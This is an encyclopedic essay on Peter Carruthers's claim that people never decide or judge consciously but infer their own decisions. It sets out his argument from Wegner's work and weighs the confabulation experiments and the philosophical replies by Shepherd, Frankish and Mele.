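# Peter Carruthers's argument that decisions and judgments are never conscious

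## From Wegner's claim about the will to Carruthers's question (2002 to 2007)

In 2007 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that nobody ever makes a decision consciously, and he later extended this claim to judgments and to thought in general. People are conscious of what they see and feel, of mental images, and of the words they say silently to themselves. Carruthers holds that they have to infer their own decisions from such things, and that they do it so fast that they do not notice.

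A woman reading in a stuffy room silently says to herself, "I'll open the window", then gets up and opens it. Most people would call the silent sentence her decision, or would at least say that she was conscious of deciding as she said it. Carruthers agrees that the sentence is conscious and helps cause her to get up, but he denies that any event in the sequence is both conscious and her decision. On his account, whatever settled that she would open the window happened outside her awareness.

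Carruthers is a Distinguished University Professor at the University of Maryland, where he works on the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. He trained as a Wittgensteinian and taught at Sheffield before he moved to the United States.

According to Joshua Shepherd, one of his critics, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Carruthers uses "decision" as most philosophers of action do, to mean the mental event of forming an intention. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Thinking the matter over beforehand is not yet deciding, so the woman might be conscious of every step in weighing fresh air against a draught and still not be conscious of the decision itself. A judgment is the mental event of coming to hold that something is so, for example that the room is stuffy. Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for believing, wanting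 and intending that something be the case. Decisions and judgments are also episodic thoughts, which happen at a particular time, whereas a standing belief can last for years without the person ever thinking about it. Inner speech is the silent rehearsal of words, which people experience as if they heard or spoke them.

### Wegner's illusion, taken apart

Carruthers's argument began as a response to Daniel Wegner, a Harvard psychologist whose book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* came out in 2002. Wegner started from the observation that people sometimes do things without feeling that they are doing them. Some people with brain damage have an "alien hand" that unbuttons clothes or moves pieces on a draughts board without their feeling that they willed it. At Victorian séances, people sat with their hands on a table and felt it move by itself, until Michael Faraday put force gauges under their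 hands and found that they were pushing it. People also sometimes feel that they are doing something they are not, as when gamblers feel that a careful throw will make the dice land the way they want.

Wegner concluded that the feeling of willing an act comes from an inference. People feel that they willed an act when a thought of it comes just before it and fits it, and there is no other obvious cause. He asked readers to imagine someone who always happens to think of a tree branch moving just before the wind moves it. She would soon feel that she was moving the branch. Wegner thought that unconscious processes ordinarily produce both the act and the thought that precedes it, and that the thought signals the act as a car's indicator signals a turn.

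Carruthers borrowed the book's title for his paper *The illusion of conscious will* (2007), in which he accepts Wegner's conclusion but rejects most of his arguments for it. He finds four different claims in the book and thinks only one threatens conscious will.

One claim is that there is no uncaused will, meaning no part of the mind that starts actions without itself being caused to do so. This is probably true, but it doesn't rule out conscious will. The stuffiness and the woman's dislike of it were among the causes of her decision, yet the decision could still have been a conscious event that made her stand up.

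Wegner also claims that nobody is directly aware of willing as the cause of an act. He follows David Hume, who pointed out that people never observe causation itself, in billiard balls or in their own minds, and see only that one thing regularly follows another. Carruthers can agree with this too. If the woman were conscious of deciding, and her deciding made her get up, she would have decided consciously even though she had to infer that one caused the other, just as she infers that a match lit the fire.

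The evidence does not establish the seemingly more threatening claim that conscious "willings" and actions are joint effects of some unconscious cause, so that the willing never causes the action. If that were true of every action, conscious will would have no effect on what we do. The evidence consists of cases in which the feeling of willing occurs without the act, or the act without the feeling, and these show only that the feeling is fallible. Even if an action has an unconscious cause, that cause could produce a conscious willing that then causes the action. Wegner answered critics who made the point about fallibility by saying that if the feeling really tracked the cause of an act, it should never be wrong, and that a mind with separate systems for genuine and counterfeit willing would be absurdly badly designed. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the feeling of willing as a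 direct reading of the causes of action. It does not show that conscious thoughts have no effect, and Wegner did not think it did. He told the same critics that thought can of course cause action, and that his book was about the feeling.

The remaining claim is that people have only interpretive access to their own decisions. A person has interpretive access to a mental event when she infers it from evidence, as she does when working out what somebody else is thinking. Psychologists call the faculty for working out other people's thoughts the mindreading system. Carruthers later built the interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory on this idea, and he sets it out in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…* (Carruthers 2011). According to this theory, people learn of their own attitudes by turning the same mindreading system on themselves. They have more evidence in their own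 case, because nobody else can hear their inner speech or see their mental images. The main support for the theory comes from experiments in which people confabulate, that is, sincerely give a false account of their own minds or reasons.

If this is right about the woman at the window, what she takes for awareness of her decision is a belief about it, which her mindreading system inferred from the sentence she heard in her head and the fact that she was getting up. The belief may well be true, but she was never directly aware of the decision itself. That is why Carruthers thinks this claim, unlike the others, would mean that there is no conscious will.

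### A test for conscious thoughts

Carruthers needs a premise about consciousness to get from "known only by interpretation" to "not conscious". He had defended one in *Conscious thinking* (1998), which holds that a thought is conscious only if the person has immediate access to it. Immediate access is awareness of one's own mental event that does not depend on interpreting one's behaviour, situation or other mental states. His example is jealousy. A person may have a jealous thought consciously, or she may look back over her conduct at a party and realise that she was acting out of jealousy. In the second case she learns something true about herself, but the jealousy does not become conscious in the way the thought was.

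The test allows computation inside a self-contained mechanism but rules out inference that draws on what the person believes about her surroundings or her own recent thoughts. Conscious thought is still possible under this test. Suppose the brain stores thoughts as sentences in a code of its own. A simple mechanism could then take any active sentence and embed it in a longer one meaning "I am thinking that…", which would give the person knowledge of the thought without such inference. Carruthers adds in *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, a paper from the mid-2000s, that the code could tag each sentence as a belief or a desire, so that the mechanism would report the attitude as well. Whether humans have such a mechanism is an empirical question, and he thinks the confabulation experiments count against it.

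Carruthers claims support for the test from people who disagree about almost everything else. Philosophers in Wittgenstein's tradition stress first-person authority: if someone sincerely says what she is thinking, others are entitled to take her word for it unless they have direct evidence against it. She could hardly have that standing if she knew her thoughts by interpretation, Carruthers argues, because an interpreter of herself has more evidence than her friends but no better position. (A critic could turn this round, give up the authority and keep the conscious thoughts.)

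Higher-order theorists, who included Carruthers when he wrote both papers, hold that a mental state is conscious when the person is aware of it or could readily become so. Someone who sees a ripe tomato can judge without reasoning that she is having an experience of red, and Carruthers requires that a conscious thought be accessible in the same way. Inner-sense theorists, who believe the mind has a kind of scanner trained on its own states, can accept this test if they think the scanner runs by itself, regardless of what the person believes. Such a scanner processes its input but still gives immediate access in Carruthers's sense. Inner-sense theorists have to reject the test only if they think the scanner's results vary with the person's beliefs about her circumstances or her other thoughts.

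None of this affects the many people who hold what philosophers call a first-order view, on which a state is conscious because it is available to guide thought and action, whether or not the person is aware of being in it. Shepherd points out that they can call a mental event conscious even though introspection never finds it, and Carruthers acknowledges this. The woman's decision steers her legs, makes her put down the book and stops her making plans that involve staying in the chair. If such availability is enough to make the decision conscious, it does not matter how she comes to know what she decided.

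In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers replies that a first-order theorist can say an unnoticed experience still feels like something to have. Thoughts, he maintains, have no feel beyond that of the images and emotions that come with them, so when we are unaware of a thought, there is nothing left for the word "conscious" to describe. This reply works only against someone who agrees that thoughts have no feel of their own and who doesn't count availability as a kind of consciousness. Many philosophers do count it, under the name "access consciousness". In the 1998 paper, Carruthers called immediate access a presupposition of the common-sense idea of consciousness, and told readers who rejected it to take the rest of his argument as showing only what follows if that test is right.

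His own views have since shifted towards the objectors'. The website Closer to Truth quotes him in 2011 as inclined to explain conscious experience by global broadcasting, which makes information available at once to many systems in the mind, such as memory, reasoning and speech. But he told Scientific American that decisions and judgments are not conscious on that theory either.

Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, notes that even David Rosenthal, a leading higher-order theorist, rejects this test. Rosenthal requires only that awareness of a state involve no *conscious* inference, so quick, unnoticed self-interpretation would pass. Carruthers answers that a person could then have a conscious pain merely because she had unconsciously concluded, from her behaviour and circumstances, that she was in pain, and he finds that very hard to accept. This is a good answer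 for pains but a weaker one for decisions, which on his own account have no feel that could be missing. Peters also objects that being aware of a state is different from knowing what kind of state it is. Somebody might be immediately aware of a decision simply as "that", and need interpretation only to classify it as a decision. This is coherent, but some mechanism besides the mindreading system would have to supply the bare awareness, and Carruthers sees no independent reason to believe in one.

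### When Carruthers believed in conscious thinking

For years Carruthers used this same test but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996), he argued that people do much of their conscious thinking in natural-language sentences. In his 1998 paper, he turns this into a dilemma about inner speech. Either silent sentences merely express thoughts that the mind has already formed in some other medium, or they are part of the thinking.

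Carruthers argued that if the words we hear in inner speech merely express thoughts, then those thoughts are not conscious. Someone who hears "I just have time to get to the bank" in her head has to work out from context whether the words concern money or a river, as she would if a friend had said them. She does not notice doing this, because the words seem to arrive with their meaning, but she is conscious of an interpretation of the thought rather than the thought itself.

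The other possibility is that the sentence itself has the effects a thought would have. Suppose a man says to himself that the world is getting warmer and he must use less fuel, and that this sentence causes him to form the intention to walk to work. Suppose also that his mind does not first translate the sentence into some silent code and act on the translation. The sentence, once understood, is then the thought, or part of it. His mind still has to interpret the words, but it does so before the event that functions as the thought, so he can be immediately aware of that event.

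The choice was between thinking in language and having no conscious thoughts at all, apart from images such as those people use to work out how to fit boxes into a car. Carruthers preferred the first option but left the decision to his readers, and he did so again in Carruthers (2005), a chapter also called *Conscious Thinking*. *Conscious experience versus conscious thought* moves partway toward the second option. The words "The door is open" can express a belief, ask a question, hint that somebody should shut the door, or introduce a supposition. Tone of voice does not settle which, because it also needs interpreting. So a person might be immediately aware of the content of her thought, that the door is open, but have to infer that she is judging it to be so. Carruthers concluded that there might be conscious thinking without any conscious judging or wanting. By the time of *Introspection*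 (2009), he denied outright that people have introspective access to their judgments and decisions, though he still allowed it for images, feelings and bodily sensations.

Carruthers used the same test throughout, but he changed his mind about whether a sentence in the head can function as a judgment or a decision. The test alone therefore could not show that decisions are unconscious.

### The argument of 2007

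The same issue comes up in the 2007 paper as a gap in Wegner's case. Many psychologists divide reasoning into System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and effortful and uses conscious steps such as inner speech. Perhaps people know what System 1 has decided only by interpreting themselves. The woman's "I'll open the window" could still be a decision of System 2, and she is as immediately aware of that sentence as anyone could wish. Carruthers fills the gap with a claim about what an event has to do before it deserves to be called an act of will. He regards the claim as a priori, meaning that it rests on the idea of a will and not on experiments. With it in place, the argument has three premises:

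1. A decision is conscious only if the person who makes it has immediate access to it.
2. Apart from inner speech and other imagery, people have only interpretive access to the events that might be their decisions.
3. A decision settles what a person will do without any further reasoning about whether to do it, and a sentence in inner speech does not.

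## Do people know their own decisions only by interpretation? The experiments and their critics

The claim that people know their own decisions only by interpretation is the part of this argument that experiments can best test. Whether it is true depends on how the mind is built, and Carruthers compares two designs in the 2007 paper.

In both designs, the senses send information to several systems at once. Some of these form beliefs, others form desires, and one makes decisions and sends instructions to the muscles. In the design Carruthers favours, the mindreading system draws only on this sensory information, mental images (including inner speech) and memory. The rival design adds a connection from the decision-making system, so when the woman in the stuffy room decides to open the window, her mindreading system detects the decision directly, without having to infer it from the sentence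 in her head.

Carruthers rejects the extra connection mainly because of the pattern of people's mistakes. People misreport their own minds in the kind of situation that would mislead an onlooker, and they don't notice that they are guessing. If the connection existed, misleading circumstances shouldn't affect their reports, and they should notice when it gave them no information.

He also asks what the connection would be for. If it evolved to let people catch and correct faults in their own reasoning, natural selection should have made them good at this, but they are bad at it without training. This reason is much weaker, because the connection could be useful in simpler ways, such as letting someone call off a movement she has just decided on or warn a companion of what she is about to do.

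In later work Carruthers added an argument from autism and schizophrenia. His opponents Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich believe that people have a separate mechanism for knowing their own minds. They offered autism as a case in which mindreading is poor but self-knowledge is intact, and schizophrenia as a case of the reverse. Carruthers replies that autistic people who have trouble understanding other minds have comparable trouble understanding their own. Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is moving their limbs, and he attributes this to a fault in how the brain predicts the sensory results of the body's movements.

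The point about autism doesn't help decide between the two designs of 2007. Both contain a single mindreading system, so damage to it should impair knowledge of both oneself and others, with or without the extra connection. Schizophrenia is more relevant, because a break in the connection would produce someone who understood other people normally but lost track of her own decisions. Carruthers thinks nobody has found a clear case of this.

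### Mistakes about reasons

The best-known confabulation experiment came about by accident. In *Telling more than we can know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe trying to manipulate the smell of clothes on display in a shop. That failed, but they noticed an effect of position. They had asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

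In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who saw the description only afterwards guessed that it would have added to the effect. Those who had read it as part of the scene were therefore no more accurate than those who could only guess, as Carruthers would expect.

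Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their study can't rule out that people sometimes observe their own thinking correctly as it happens. The shoppers answered after the event, and they might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Shepherd has a more basic objection. He imagines a father, Dan, with one ice cream sandwich and two children. Dan tells himself that he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's delight and gives it to her. He doesn't realise that he favours her, and afterwards he makes up a story about how much she deserved it. Dan is wrong about why he chose her, but it doesn't follow that he was unaware of choosing her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection to how others have used the stockings study. The study concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspecting a decision would mean being aware of the deciding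 itself. This seems right about the stockings study. The shoppers knew which pair they had picked, and in any case they had been asked to judge quality.

Carruthers also cites evidence from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to relieve epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" so that only a patient's right hemisphere received it, and the patient got up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke. That answer had to come from his left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not received the word.

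This comes closer to what Carruthers needs, because the patient credits himself with an intention that he seems to have just made up. But surgery had cut off the speaking half of his brain from the event that got him moving, so he would have had to guess even if other people are directly aware of their decisions. Carruthers answers that the patient felt that he simply knew his intention, and that if direct awareness were normal, he should have noticed it was missing. Against this, Shepherd cites Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols, who point out that people in confabulation experiments often sound unsure and start by saying "I don't know", so these people may be doing something different from those who confidently report a decision.

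The 2007 paper also drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. In a standard experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenters tell some of them to write it and remind others that they are free to refuse. Earlier studies found that the students who felt free moved further towards the opinion in the essay. People might shift in this way if they were interpreting themselves, since an essay they chose to write is better evidence of what they think than one they had to write.

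Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference between the two groups. The 1983 study they based theirs on had only ten people in each group. In the replication, people who argued against their own view did end up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote on a neutral topic, whether or not they were free to refuse. Perhaps having to think of arguments was enough to sway them. The experiment concerns attitudes, so it provides little evidence about whether people know when they have made a decision.

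### Mistakes about having decided

A better test is whether people can be wrong about having decided at all. In *Mental imagery and the illusion of conscious will*, the philosopher Rimkevičius (2021) sorts the evidence by the kind of mistake people make, which can be about whether, when, what or why they decided. He gives most weight to mistakes about whether they decided, since someone who is wrong about that can't be right about the rest.

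Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had tried to produce such mistakes in 1999. A volunteer and an assistant posing as another volunteer put their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys. They were to stop every 30 seconds or so. After each stop the volunteer marked on a line how far she had intended it, from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Usually the assistant let her stop where she liked, but on four rounds the assistant forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The volunteer heard the word "swan" through headphones 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after.

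Volunteers rated the free stops at 56% on average. Their ratings for forced stops averaged about 44% when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and about 60% when it came 5 seconds before. The ratings were also high at 1 second, but dropped again when the word came after the stop. Carruthers attributes this pattern to the mindreading system. The volunteer has just been thinking of a swan and the cursor has stopped on the swan, so she concludes that she decided to stop there.

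If he is right, people were claiming decisions that somebody else had made. But all the averages lie near the middle of the scale. Shepherd thinks the 56% for free stops shows that volunteers were confused about what, if anything, they had decided, and he would expect nearly 100% from people left alone with the mouse. Walter (2014), in *Willusionism, epiphenomenalism, and the feeling of conscious will*, makes the same point and adds others, which Rimkevičius summarises. The averages come from very unequal numbers of rounds, since each person had only four forced stops but 23 or 32 free ones. The assistant had to keep pushing to maintain the pretence, and so may have influenced the free stops too. Volunteers may also have wanted to stop on the swan anyway, because they had just heard the word and could reach few other toys in the time.

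Wegner and Wheatley had looked into that last possibility. On free stops, people landed 7.60 cm from a toy they had just heard named and 7.83 cm from it when the word named something not in the picture, not a real difference. But volunteers said afterwards that they had often searched for the toys they heard named, and someone can head for the swan without reaching it. The data are also thin. Of the 51 volunteers, between 27 and 40 gave usable ratings at each timing, and only eight gave them at all four.

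Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, explains the middling ratings more simply. With two people's hands on the board, a volunteer could easily take the question to be how much her own push had contributed, and she couldn't tell whether her partner was leading or following. This would explain why people rated forced stops, at 52% overall, almost as high as free ones. It doesn't explain why hearing "swan" five seconds before the stop raised the rating, unless the word also made her push towards the swan.

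Carruthers's other main example has held up less well. In *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked people to move their left or right index finger when they heard the click of a device that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain. When the experimenters aimed the device at the motor areas, people who moved within 200 milliseconds chose the finger on the side of the body opposite the pulse 80% of the time, without noticing the bias. Those who took longer showed no bias. Carruthers argued that the pulse must have moved the finger without any decision, since the brain does not make decisions in the motor cortex, and that people then wrongly believed they had made one.

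Shepherd replies that the pulse only changed how often people chose each finger, and that the experimenters never say what people reported about deciding. He also argues that the motor cortex is not so remote from decision-making, citing an experiment in which people had to say which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The reflexes in their arms grew stronger as they came closer to an answer. The pulse may have settled the choice for people who were already close to choosing the finger it favored.

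The effect may not exist. Mark Hallett, one of the original experimenters, later tried to reproduce it. *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection* (Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett, 2003) found that people showed no preference for the opposite hand. Carruthers still cited the 1992 result in 2009. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett, 2019) found that a weak electric current did not change which hand its 13 participants chose either.

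Rimkevičius is willing to concede the older experiments to the critics, because he thinks newer ones make a better case. In 2015 Schlegel and colleagues hypnotised people and told them to squeeze a stress ball whenever a semicircle appeared on a screen. After waking them, the experimenters told them that the recording equipment would occasionally calibrate itself, which might make their forearms contract. When the semicircles appeared, people squeezed, and most said afterwards that the machine had made them do it, though it had done nothing. Their brain activity did not differ significantly from when they had been openly told to squeeze.

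Hypnotic suggestion can test whether people know their own decisions only if those acting on a suggestion have made one. Psychologists disagree about whether they form an intention without being aware of it or form none at all. If they form none, there is no decision for them to be unaware of. Hypnosis might also block an awareness that people normally have, although Rimkevičius knows of no evidence that it does.

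In 2016, Olson and colleagues used a sham brain scanner instead of hypnosis. The scanner was broken but still hummed, and people inside it were asked to choose a number from 0 to 100. Those who believed that the scanner could influence their thoughts felt less responsible for the choice than those who believed it could only read their thoughts. Some said that the number had been put into their heads, or that they had tried to change it and couldn't. So a convincing story can make people disown a choice. It is less clear that they were unaware of choosing, since they knew which number they had ended up with and were mistaken about where it came from.

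In both experiments, people disowned something they had done. Rimkevičius acknowledges that neither experiment shows people claiming a decision they never made, which Wegner and Wheatley had hoped to show with their cursor experiment.

### Mistakes about when and what

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to move a finger whenever they liked, and to note on a fast clock when they first felt the urge or intention to move. A brain signal that predicted the movement began before the time people reported, and Libet concluded that the decision had been unconscious. Critics object that an urge is not yet a decision, and that the signal may reflect background brain activity rather than the start of a movement.

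In Banks and Isham's 2009 version of the experiment, volunteers pressed a button and then heard a sound or saw a video of the finger pressing it, sometimes with a slight delay. When this feedback was delayed, they reported a later time for their intention to press, although the feedback could not have affected when they formed it. Rimkevičius concludes that they were inferring the time, because he sees no reason why people would rely on outside cues if they had reliable inner ones.

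People who are directly aware of their decisions might still need other evidence to time them, because placing an event to within a fraction of a second is much harder than knowing that it happened. Someone can be certain that a door has just slammed and still need to look at a clock to say when. The experiment counts against an inner sense that dates decisions precisely, but a defender of conscious decisions doesn't have to believe in one.

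In "choice blindness" experiments, people seem to be wrong about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and their explanations were just like those people gave for faces they had chosen. The experimenters later did the same with jam, tea, moral opinions and voting intentions.

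These people acted as if they had decided to point to a face they had rejected, and Rimkevičius counts this as a mistake about the content of a decision. But the experimenters questioned them after the switch, when they were holding a photograph they had every reason to think they had picked. They may have been fully aware of their decision when they pointed and then trusted the photograph over their memory. To rule this out, experimenters would have to find out what people were aware of as they chose, before giving them anything misleading to interpret.

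### Intentions without movement

People also report intentions when they have not moved, and so have no movement of their own to interpret. Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) asked volunteers to extend a finger every 5 to 10 seconds without planning when. A tone sounded now and then, and volunteers were to hold back if they had already decided to move. They often held back, and the timing suggested that at least some of them had already decided.

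Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of patients who were awake while doctors assessed them for surgery. Weak stimulation of the parietal region, towards the back of the brain, made patients want or intend to move a hand, arm or foot. With stronger stimulation they thought they had moved, though their muscles showed no sign of it. When the experimenters stimulated the premotor region, further forward, patients moved but denied having intended to.

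Rimkevičius answers that people in such cases interpret their mental images. He adopts the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow's theory that imagining an action means starting the process that would normally produce it and stopping it at the last stage. Matsuhashi and Hallett's volunteers may have been picturing the finger movement when the tone sounded. The tone prompted them to consider whether they had decided to move, and they took the image as a sign that they had. In Desmurget's patients, stimulating an early stage of the process could have produced an image that felt like an intention, while stimulating a later stage produced movement without any image.

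The proposal fits Carruthers's theory, which already counts images among the evidence people use to interpret themselves. Rimkevičius also points out that parietal and supplementary motor areas are active both when people report intending to move and when they only imagine moving. But the same overlap would be expected if imagining a movement uses some of the brain mechanisms for intending one. In that case, an image might accompany a real decision without being how the person knows about it. Neither side can easily use Desmurget's results, because a sudden desire to move one's hand is not a decision, and neither are the urges Libet asked about.

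Someone could accept all these experiments and still hold that people are usually aware of their decisions directly and fall back on interpretation when something goes wrong. Rimkevičius allows this, but thinks that defenders of this view must explain when people switch from one to the other, and why their mistakes are so like those of an onlooker. Carruthers's theory is simpler, but to establish it he has to generalise from hypnotised people, split-brain patients and sham scanners to a woman who weighs fresh air against a draught and makes up her mind. None of these experiments observed anyone at the moment of making such a decision.

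Rimkevičius suggests testing his view by repeating the studies of intention without movement and asking people whether they had an image of the action in mind. If he is right, people who never form mental images should report fewer intentions when they have not moved.

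## Why saying "I shall do it" to oneself is not a decision: the 2007 argument and the replies

Carruthers argues that the woman's silent "I'll open the window" is not a conscious System 2 decision by examining how the sentence leads her to get up from her chair.

### How a silent sentence leads to action

Carruthers borrows the mechanism from Keith Frankish, who thinks that people do decide consciously. In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish divides the mind into a basic level, which works much like System 1, and a "supermind" that people build on top of it when they reason deliberately. At the upper level, accepting a claim means committing oneself to a policy, such as using the claim as a premise when working out what to do.

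A policy has no effect unless something makes the person keep to it. For decisions, Frankish explains this by the person's basic-level beliefs and desires. She believes that she has decided to do something, and she has a standing desire to do what she has decided. These move her to act, just as wanting juice and believing there is some in the fridge would move her to go there.

Carruthers applies this to decisions in general. For the woman at the window, the steps would be:

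1. She says to herself, "I'll open the window", and hears the words in her head.
2. Her mindreading system interprets the words, and she comes to believe that she has decided to open the window.
3. This belief combines with her standing desire to do what she has decided.
4. System 1 settles on opening the window and sends instructions to her muscles.

She is conscious of only the first step, but Carruthers places the decision at the fourth. A decision has to settle whether she will act, and after the first step that still depends on reasoning she is unaware of. She could say the same sentence and stay in the chair if she took her words as a joke, or cared more about staying warm than about keeping to her decisions. The sentence gives her a reason to open the window, which her System 1 reasoning takes into account much as it might a friend's remark.

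For Carruthers, a decision must settle whether to do something, but it can leave open how to do it. Someone who decides at breakfast to buy a book in town still has to choose a shop and work out how to get there, but she can do so without asking herself again whether to buy the book. If she decides to open a window, she has almost nothing left to work out, because she knows how to do it. But if Frankish's mechanism is at work, silently saying "I'll buy that book" doesn't settle even whether she will buy it, because System 1 must still move from her belief that she has decided, and her desire to do what she has decided, to an intention to buy the book.

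Carruthers considers two ways of defending the claim that the sentence is a decision. The first is that it is the last step in System 2. The woman has finished weighing fresh air against the draught and has nothing left to think about consciously. Frankish takes this line in *How we know our conscious minds* (2009). He holds that people have interpretive access to their unconscious thoughts but introspective access to their conscious ones, and that a sentence in inner speech can be a decision if it ends the higher-level reasoning on the topic. Carruthers thinks this is not enough, because a decision must be the last piece of deliberation before the action at any level. If a committee finishes its discussion and votes for a new roof, but the board then considers whether to follow its advice, the board makes the decision.

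The other defence is that System 2 consists of System 1 operations, as a running program consists of hardware operations. The steps after the silent sentence would then be part of deciding, and it would be a mistake to look for the "real" decision among them. But those steps include a belief, a desire and a conclusion about whether to open the window, so they are themselves practical reasoning. And if the whole sequence is the decision, the woman is immediately aware of only its first part.

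Shepherd points out, in discussing confabulation, that people can be aware of reaching for a mug without knowing about the fine adjustments that guide the hand. A defender of conscious decisions could say that the woman can likewise be aware of deciding without being aware of the four steps. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the adjustments affect how the person reaches for the mug, while the hidden steps determine whether the woman gets up.

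### Deciding as an act of assent

Shepherd finds it plausible that a decision must lead to action without further practical reasoning, but he doesn't think it must lead to movement. He imagines Jeff, who is listening to Jane at a party when he hears his own name across the room. Jeff decides to be polite and keep listening to Jane, so his decision directs his attention without moving his body. Carruthers once conceded that decisions of this sort can be conscious, as when someone doing a jigsaw tells himself to pay attention to the shape. Shepherd asks why other decisions can't then be conscious too. The question is fair because, on the 2007 argument, what the person tells himself would only prompt a decision.

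His main reply is that the decision may not be the sentence itself. For the sake of argument, he adopts a model from Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, on which deciding is a momentary mental act of assenting to a plan. The intention forms in that act, not after it. Saying "I'll do it" may accompany the assent but is not the same thing. The person decides consciously if she is aware of assenting from start to finish. Her awareness of a slamming door is different, because the door starts to slam slightly before she hears it.

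Shepherd's example is an office worker who wants to go home early. She concludes that leaving would be best but stays undecided for a few seconds while she goes over the reasons for staying. Then she says to herself, "I'm leaving", and stands up. On Mele's model, she assents to leaving as she says the words, and her assent creates the intention that makes her stand up. The belief that she has decided and the desire to carry out her decisions play no part.

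If Mele is right, decisions could still be conscious even though a silent sentence can't settle anything. But for the worker's decision to be conscious, she must be immediately aware of something besides her words, her feelings and the sensation of getting up. Carruthers says she is immediately aware of nothing else, and that she interprets these things as signs of having decided. Shepherd thinks the confabulation experiments don't establish that claim, and the doubts about those experiments support him. But the doubts don't show that anyone is aware of a separate act of assent, and Shepherd says he has not shown that people ever decide consciously.

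He also argues that the belief and desire in Carruthers's account are unnecessary. An intention already includes a readiness to carry out the plan, so someone who intends to leave doesn't need a further desire to do what she has decided. People usually form the belief that they have decided afterwards, and it would be odd if the part of the mind that makes decisions had to be informed that it had made one before it could proceed.

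This is convincing if the assent has already produced an intention, but Carruthers denies that it has. In his account the belief and the desire help to create the intention, so it doesn't matter that they would be useless once it existed. The detour is also less odd given the design of the mind he proposes. The decision-making system receives inner speech as something heard, and it can't act on a sentence until another part of the mind has worked out what the sentence means. Shepherd has a stronger case in asking for evidence that the mind takes this route when people act at once.

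Frankish's account gives Carruthers little support on immediate actions. As Shepherd reads him, Frankish's account of practical decisions covers only intentions to do something later. Frankish introduced the belief and the desire to explain how such intentions guide planning, and how people stick to them or give in to temptation. A woman who plans at breakfast to buy a book may need a reason to stick to the plan when she passes a café, but nobody needs a policy to open a window two steps away. Carruthers may still be right that the same mechanism works in both cases, but he needs a separate argument for extending Frankish's account to immediate actions. Shepherd's objection leaves the mechanism in place for later actions, though, and most of the decisions people care about, such as whether to change jobs or have a child, are about later actions.

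### How much depends on the word "decision"

Shepherd then supposes that Carruthers is right about the mechanism. Someone on a couch considers getting up in five seconds, says to himself "sounds good", and starts counting. His assent doesn't form an intention, but it raises to 0.9 the probability that his unconscious processes will form one. They do, and he gets up when the count ends. Shepherd suggests that the conscious assent controlled the outcome because it made it so likely, and that we might reasonably call the whole process a conscious decision.

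Shepherd admits that this would change the concept. Mele and Carruthers both say that a decision happens when the intention forms, and the man in this story is not aware of that moment. Under the revised concept, he would need to be aware only of the assent that reliably starts the process. Shepherd would not revise the concept if unconscious processes commonly overruled what people had assented to. He thinks they sometimes do, in cases of weakness of will, but that assent is reliable in some situations. As an example, he invites readers to tell themselves to flex the left hand, the right hand or neither, and expects them to do what they told themselves to do.

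The 0.9 figure is stipulated in the example, not measured. Even so, making an outcome likely is different from settling it. A surgeon's advice may make it 90% likely that a patient will have an operation, but the patient still makes the decision. The surgeon and the patient are two people, though, while the man on the couch both assents and forms the intention. Shepherd's revision may well satisfy anyone who asks whether the man himself decided, and whether he was conscious while doing so. But Carruthers asks which event was the decision, and his answer would be the same if the probability were 0.99.

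Vierkant (2017), in *Choice in a two systems world*, describes choice in a way that fits both answers. He follows Pamela Hieronymi, who thinks that nobody can form an intention simply by deciding to form it, just as nobody can believe something at will. But people can deliberately bring about the conditions in which they will form one, for example by going to the library or concentrating on a problem. Hieronymi calls this managerial control. Vierkant argues that making a choice is managerial too. It consists of attending to a question whose answer is unclear, then refusing to reopen it when more thought would do no good. That would explain why choosing can be hard work even when the options seem equally good and tossing a coin would be easy.

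Carruthers could accept nearly all of this as a description of what the woman does consciously before System 1 decides. To that extent, the dispute is about which part of an agreed sequence to call a "decision", and no experiment could settle it. But Carruthers and Mele would still disagree about two things if they stopped using the word. Mele's model requires an awareness of assenting that doesn't come from interpreting one's words and feelings, and Carruthers denies that people have any such awareness. They also disagree about whether a conscious event can produce an intention directly, or only through a belief that one has decided. Experiments should be able to test the second disagreement, because if Carruthers is right, changing how people interpret their own silent sentences should change whether they act on them.

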